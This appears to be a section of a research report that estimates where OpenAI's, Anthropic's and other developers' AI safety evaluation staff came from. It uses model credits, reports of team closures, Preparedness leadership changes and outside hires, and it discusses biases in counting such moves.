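The GPT-4o credits list 45 people under preparedness, safety and policy. OpenAI had already credited 15 of them in its GPT-4 report 17 months earlier. The count depends on how the names are matched. Requiring identical names would give 14, because one person is listed as Josh in the older document and Joshua in the newer one. Matching only surnames would give 20, because five of the others share a surname with someone else who worked on GPT-4.

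Eleven of the 15 were already listed under safety and policy evaluations in 2023. Of the other four, two had earlier trust and safety credits, one was a security engineer who had helped with testing, and one had worked on the product.

The match doesn't show that OpenAI staffs its evaluations from its safety teams. Eleven of these people were already doing evaluation work in 2023, and neither document gives their earlier jobs. The match gives an earlier, different job for only four of the 45, and some of those four may not have been evaluators even in 2024, since the block also covers policy staff and people who train the model to refuse requests.

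The other 30 people do not appear anywhere in the GPT-4 report. Many probably joined OpenAI after March 2023, but their absence doesn't prove it. Some may have worked there already, on projects unrelated to GPT-4, and OpenAI thanked other employees without naming them. Someone who was a contractor in 2023 and an employee in 2024 could also be missing from the first list. Without further evidence, the share of the 45 who joined OpenAI during those 17 months could be from zero to 67%.

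For comparison with the 30 absences, OpenAI lists 63 core contributors to GPT-4o's image and audio abilities, and 20 of them are in the GPT-4 credits.

| People credited on GPT-4o | Number | Also credited on GPT-4 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety block | 45 | 15 | 33% |
| Safety block and system card list | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| System card list only | 32 | 2 | 6% |
| Core contributors, image and audio | 63 | 20 | 32% |

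The safety block and the image and audio group have almost the same share of people from 2023. Leaving the five people who are in both groups out of the image and audio group lowers its share only to 29%. So most of the absences probably reflect how fast the whole company was growing, and they aren't evidence that OpenAI recruited safety staff from outside more than it did other staff.

Of the 32 people named only for the system card, two were in the GPT-4 credits, and one of those two had a communications credit. The gap between this share and the safety block's would rarely arise by chance. This is the best evidence in the credits that people new to OpenAI did much of the work of testing GPT-4o and writing up the results. It is weak evidence about evaluators, because the list also includes lawyers and press officers, and because some people who contribute to a system card might not be credited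 in a technical report.

Of the 24 people credited with safety and policy evaluations on GPT-4, only 12 are on one of the two GPT-4o safety lists from a year and a half later, which suggests that any list of where these staff came from goes out of date quickly. At least three of the others have GPT-4o credits for different work, two of them for leading parts of the model's vision work. Those two had also worked on vision in 2023, so they had probably helped with the safety tests of their own feature and then carried on with their main job.

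### What happened to staff from closed safety teams

OpenAI has closed three teams whose staff we might expect to have moved into evaluations. Superalignment worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, AGI Readiness advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for such systems, and Mission Alignment promoted the company's stated mission. Press reports describe what happened to each team's leaders in some detail but contain very little about other staff.

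| Team | Closed | Leaders | Other staff | Reported moves into evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Both resigned | Moved into wider research, though some left | None |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Resigned | Split among other teams | None |
| Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Became chief futurist | Moved to "similar work" | None |

OpenAI folded its Superalignment team into its broader research efforts, according to Fortune (2024), which relayed a Bloomberg report. The team's size is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of it stayed. The nearest figure is an estimate that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16, which Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, attributed to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. He had quit in April 2024, four months before the interview, so he must have learned of later departures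 from former colleagues or public announcements. OpenAI gave Goldman a statement about its safety record that, as she reported it, did not address the number.

If Kokotajlo was right, about 14 people left, or 47%. Goldman named ten people who had left that year, including both heads of Superalignment. Kokotajlo also told her that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Some of them may have moved to evaluations, but projects similar to long-term safety research are more likely to be other research.

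Fortune (2024) later reported that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left by August. This is a much larger claim than Kokotajlo's, since it covers everyone who worked on safety rather than a group of about 30. The GPT-4o credits give little support for Fortune's claim. Of the eight people Goldman named as leaving after the heads of Superalignment, two are among the 45 in the GPT-4o safety block. She didn't claim to list every departure, but if half of all safety staff had left, one would expect far more than two.

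Those two names show that the groups overlapped, since at least some of the people Goldman counted as AGI safety researchers also helped make GPT-4o safe for release. Both people had left by the time her article appeared on 26 August, less than three weeks after the date on the system card.

Jan Leike, a former head of Superalignment, moved to Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, quoted his announcement that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. These are ways for people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, and Lazzaro thought the job was almost identical to his old one. Anthropic therefore hired him from outside, but not as evaluation staff.

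People who take such jobs may later become evaluators without moving. By August 2025, Anthropic's alignment science team had made evaluations of agentic misalignment a significant focus. A researcher who joined an alignment team in 2024 could have spent most of 2025 designing tests while keeping the same employer, manager and job title. Job postings, professional profiles and press reports would show no move. If this is common, safety teams supply many more evaluators than a count of transfers would show.

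Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he described his job as advising OpenAI's executives and board, although OpenAI had listed him among GPT-4's in-house testers in 2023. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reported that his team's economic research group moved under the company's chief economist and that the rest of the staff went to various other teams. The economics group's leader had run GPT-4's evaluations of economic impact, so at least one person with an evaluation credit moved out of the safety organisation then.

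According to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*, some of the team's projects were to move to Mission Alignment. One former member, whose policy work had included dangerous capability evaluations, chose to leave the company instead. That person is the only link in the public record between a closed safety team and dangerous capability testing.

OpenAI then closed Mission Alignment too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred all seven employees to other teams, and that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". An OpenAI spokesperson said the members had taken different roles doing similar work, but Data Phoenix noted that the company did not disclose the assignments. OpenAI had described the team as a support function that helped employees and the public understand its mission, so the similar work is probably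 communication or policy.

Another reason to doubt Mission Alignment as a source of evaluators is that explaining a company's mission doesn't count as safety work under the definitions used here. Anyone who did move from there to testing might be better coded as having come from neither a safety team nor a capabilities team.

OpenAI reassigned many staff in the three closures, but the records don't show that it built an evaluation team from them. The lack of reported moves into evaluation work is only weak evidence that there were none, because journalists asked where the leaders went and why people were angry, and OpenAI didn't disclose the other assignments. If three of Mission Alignment's seven members had joined an evaluation team the next day, the published accounts would be the same.

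The number of departures from a closed team is also not enough to work out how many of its members moved into evaluation work. Suppose a team had 20 members, of whom eight left the company and 12 took other jobs inside it. Any number of those 12, from none to all, could have become evaluators and still be consistent with a report that OpenAI had "distributed" them among other teams.

### Moves to and from capabilities teams

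The clearest moves between evaluations and capabilities work went out of evaluations, and all of them involved the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team.

| Head of Preparedness | Period | Where they came from | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | A professorship at MIT | AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Not reported | A healthcare applications team at OpenAI |
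| Dylan Scandinaro | From February 2026 | A safety team at Anthropic | By TNW's account, work on self-improving AI at OpenAI |

Madry's move became public when The Information reported it, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. Candela announced his own on LinkedIn in April 2025, three weeks after starting the new job, and described himself as an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. An OpenAI spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in revising the Preparedness Framework and would probably stay involved "in some capacity". Under the definitions used here, both men moved to capabilities teams, because reasoning is central to making models more able and healthcare applications are products.

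These two cases show that running an evaluation team at OpenAI hasn't been a permanent move into safety work, but they are too few to establish a rate, and both people were managers. The first two heads of Preparedness each held the job for under a year. If the people they managed moved as readily, a list of current members would omit those who had gone back to capabilities teams.

Moves in the opposite direction are much harder to find. Of the 45 people in the GPT-4o safety block, only one had purely product-related credits on GPT-4, and that person had also worked on OpenAI's library of evaluation software. The same person is a core contributor to GPT-4o's language abilities, so they may never have left product work.

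The credits may still hide a good deal of capabilities experience. Six of the 11 people already credited with safety evaluations in 2023 were also credited with work on GPT-4's pre-training data or its flagship training runs. The GPT-4 report doesn't give the order in which they did the two kinds of work, so it doesn't show whether they came from a capabilities team and later added safety testing, or came from a safety team and helped with training.

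The ten members of the GPT-4o safety block who were also core contributors to the model present a similar difficulty. Five of them were in the GPT-4 credits. Any of the other five could have been a capabilities hire who helped with safety before the launch. That would fit the schedule, since Fortune's sources said OpenAI gave staff only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety. A team with so little time is likely to borrow colleagues from the rest of the company, who then appear in the safety credits without having changed jobs.

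The line between the two kinds of team has also become less clear. In April 2025, more than a year before the disputed reports that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was spread across several teams, focused on "things like capabilities, evaluations, and safety mitigations". OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a computer-written entry in a database of AI incidents, repeats the claim that the team's duties passed to other groups. The entry dates from two days before TNW added OpenAI's denial to its own report, so it adds no independent evidence.

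If evaluators now work alongside the people who improve a model's cyber or biology skills, some of those people may start testing without changing teams. A coder who relied on team names would miss their move from capabilities work. The coder might also record a false move if an evaluator's team came under a research executive and was renamed.

Anthropic made a far larger internal transfer in August 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is ten times the size of the Frontier Red Team in late 2025. The transfer adds nobody to Anthropic's core, credited or broad count unless some of the engineers also took on testing or safeguards, because their new work does not involve testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

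It could still distort other people's figures. Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March 2026 included people who keep AI tools secure. If Glass.ai repeated the search and flagged all 150 engineers, its count would rise by 126% to 269, even if the number of evaluators stayed the same.

The transfer also reveals a gap in the coding rules, which divide internal origins into safety teams and capabilities teams. If one of these engineers starts building secure test environments for cyber evaluations in 2027, their previous job will have been in security, which is neither. Coding it as capabilities would be misleading because the engineer had stopped building products, and coding it as safety would stretch the definition. A third internal code for security, legal, infrastructure and other support teams would solve the problem, and would also fit the security engineer in the GPT-4o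 safety block.

### Hires from outside

Companies hire evaluation staff from outside and announce some of these appointments, but it is hard to find out how common outside hiring is below the top of a team.

When OpenAI introduced its Preparedness team in October 2023, it also launched the Preparedness Challenge and intended to look for new team members among the top contenders. The challenge asked entrants to describe unusual but plausible ways to misuse the company's models, and offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for using them. OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages.

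OpenAI published the names of nine winners. None of them is among the 77 people on the GPT-4o safety lists, which appeared about ten months after the competition began. The competition may have produced no hires from this group, but a winner might have joined too late to be credited, or worked on something else. OpenAI could also have hired entrants who didn't win. Nine people are too few to rule out a fairly high hiring rate. Even if OpenAI hired a quarter of winners on average, there would be a 7.5% chance that it hired none in a group of nine.

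Outside red-teamers are another obvious source of recruits, since a developer has already seen their work. The GPT-4 report names 41 of them, and none is on the GPT-4o safety lists. Two appear elsewhere in the GPT-4o card, but still as outsiders. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the share who moved onto the safety lists is about 7%. OpenAI therefore seems to have recruited hardly any safety staff from GPT-4's red-teamers over the next 17 months. This is not very surprising, because many red-teamers are academics or consultants who already have careers.

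The best-documented outside hire is Scandinaro, whom Altman announced on X in February 2026 as OpenAI's next head of preparedness. Tang (2026) reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* that he had previously been listed as a member of an AI safety team at Anthropic. Under the coding rules, his origin is another developer. The announcement doesn't show whether he ran evaluations at Anthropic or where he worked before joining it.

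The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* adds that Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company. Both articles rely on the same post by Altman, so they count as one piece of evidence that Scandinaro was hired. They are consistent with OpenAI's December 2025 vacancy for a head of preparedness.

Public information about Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is mostly about the people it wanted to hire. In February 2025 Heaton, a member of the team, encouraged engineers who worked on computer infrastructure elsewhere to apply. He wanted specialists for research on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI autonomy. This suggests that the team's engineers came from software firms and its researchers from universities, laboratories or security companies. But Heaton didn't say where his colleagues had worked,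 and his invitation doesn't show that any infrastructure engineers joined.

Heaton's description also suggests why people with government or military backgrounds may be rarer among staff than among everyone who works on the evaluations. He wrote that evaluation engineers design tests with internal leads for each subject and with outside experts. Graham's CV listed "dozens of external contractors" on the team that December. A retired military cyber specialist who advised on three tests as a contractor, for example, would have shaped the evaluations but wouldn't appear in a count of where staff came from. Measuring how much government expertise goes into Anthropic's tests would require tracing the contractors as well as the staff, and Anthropic doesn't publish their names.

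Evaluation bodies such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute seem likely sources of recruits for developers' evaluation teams, because their staff already test frontier models, but nobody seems to have published a count of such moves. People also move the other way. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had previously worked at OpenAI and co-wrote its 2021 paper on a coding model. A METR researcher's name on an old OpenAI paper therefore doesn't show that OpenAI recruited from METR.

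The six Apollo researchers due to work inside OpenAI could provide a clearer test. Their employer and the length of the pilot are public, so if any of them later joined OpenAI, an outsider could classify the move with more confidence than almost any other in this field. Frequent moves of this kind would make Apollo's independence harder to judge, but outsiders could at least see them.

Evaluation staff hired from "outside" a developer include people from rival developers and people from elsewhere, such as universities. Scandinaro's appointment moved one person from Anthropic's safety staff to OpenAI's, and Leike's move in 2024 was from OpenAI to Anthropic. Neither changed the two companies' combined total. A microbiologist who joins from a university adds to the number of people at frontier developers who can test a model. If a study of several developers reports that 60% of evaluation staff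 came from outside, readers will want to know how many of those came from a rival.

### How the developers compare

There is far more evidence about OpenAI than about any other developer, though much of it concerns a model released in 2024. The credits show that a third of the people in the GPT-4o safety block had worked on GPT-4, and that most of them had tested it. Among the heads of Preparedness, one came from a university, one from a rival, and one from an unreported job. Sandhini Agarwal, who was not one of these heads, has the best-documented path. She had been at OpenAI for five years and co-led the GPT-4 system card, and the spokesperson named her as chair of the committee that oversees decisions about safeguards.

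Anthropic has announced more hires from OpenAI's safety staff than moves into its own evaluation team. Its safeguards researchers and Frontier Red Team members can be counted, but finding their earlier jobs would require searching professional profiles. Nobody has published such a search, so there is no defensible figure for the percentage of Anthropic's evaluation staff who came from any particular source.

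It is hard to tell where Google DeepMind's evaluation staff came from, mainly because its parent company is so large. Frontier safety work has spread to many teams across Google, so transfers from Google product teams may be a common route into evaluations, but they leave almost no trace outside the company. Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported growth in 2023 and 2024, which could have come from any mixture of new graduates, rivals' staff and people from other parts of Google.

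The records for Meta and xAI contain even less information. TNW reported that at least seven OpenAI researchers went to Meta in 2025, but not what they worked on, so they could all be capabilities staff. xAI's safety team of two or three people is too small for percentages to be useful, since one appointment could change the share from outside by at least 25 percentage points.

A table of percentages for the five developers would therefore be mostly empty, and its figures would not be comparable. OpenAI's would describe people credited with safety work on one release, while the others would describe whichever individuals appeared in news coverage.

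### Why announced moves over-represent leaders

Almost everyone named in this evidence led a team. Altman announced the appointment of a head of preparedness because the role matters to customers, regulators and journalists, and because its $555,000 salary had already attracted attention. Companies don't make such announcements when a cyber evaluator in their twenties changes jobs.

An example shows how much this can distort an estimate. Suppose a team has three leaders and 27 other members, and that two of the leaders and nine of the others came from outside the company. The true share from outside is 11 in 30, or 37%. If all the leaders' moves become public but only one in ten of the others' moves do, a researcher relying on public information would find about six people. Around half of those six would have come from outside the company, because more than half would be leaders.

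The error could also go the other way if a company usually promoted its leaders from within and hired its junior staff from universities. There isn't enough evidence to know which is more common. The GPT-4o credits provide a small check because they name junior staff too. In the safety block, one of the four leads was also in the GPT-4 credits, compared with 14 of the other 41 people. The leads were slightly more likely to be new, but four people are too few for the difference to be meaningful.

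According to Obsolete, OpenAI made no public announcement when it replaced Madry or when Candela stepped down. If these leadership changes emerged only through a news report and a LinkedIn post, there is little chance of learning about transfers among the team's other members.

Press coverage also favours departures. Reports about OpenAI's closed teams name more than ten people who left the company, but hardly anyone who stayed and took another job there. Resignations over safety make news, especially when the person has posted a long explanation, but reassignments usually don't. A data set of moves built from these articles would make it look as if safety staff mostly leave, although most of AGI Readiness and all of Mission Alignment initially stayed.

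An outsider can reduce both errors by separating the evidence about leaders from the evidence about other staff. There are very few leaders and nearly all their origins are known, so these can go in a short list without percentages. For everyone else, the estimate should start from a list of the team's members, such as a set of credits, and count people without a known earlier job as unknown. For the GPT-4o safety block, that would mean reporting two people from trust and safety, one from security, one from product work, and 41 with no established origin.
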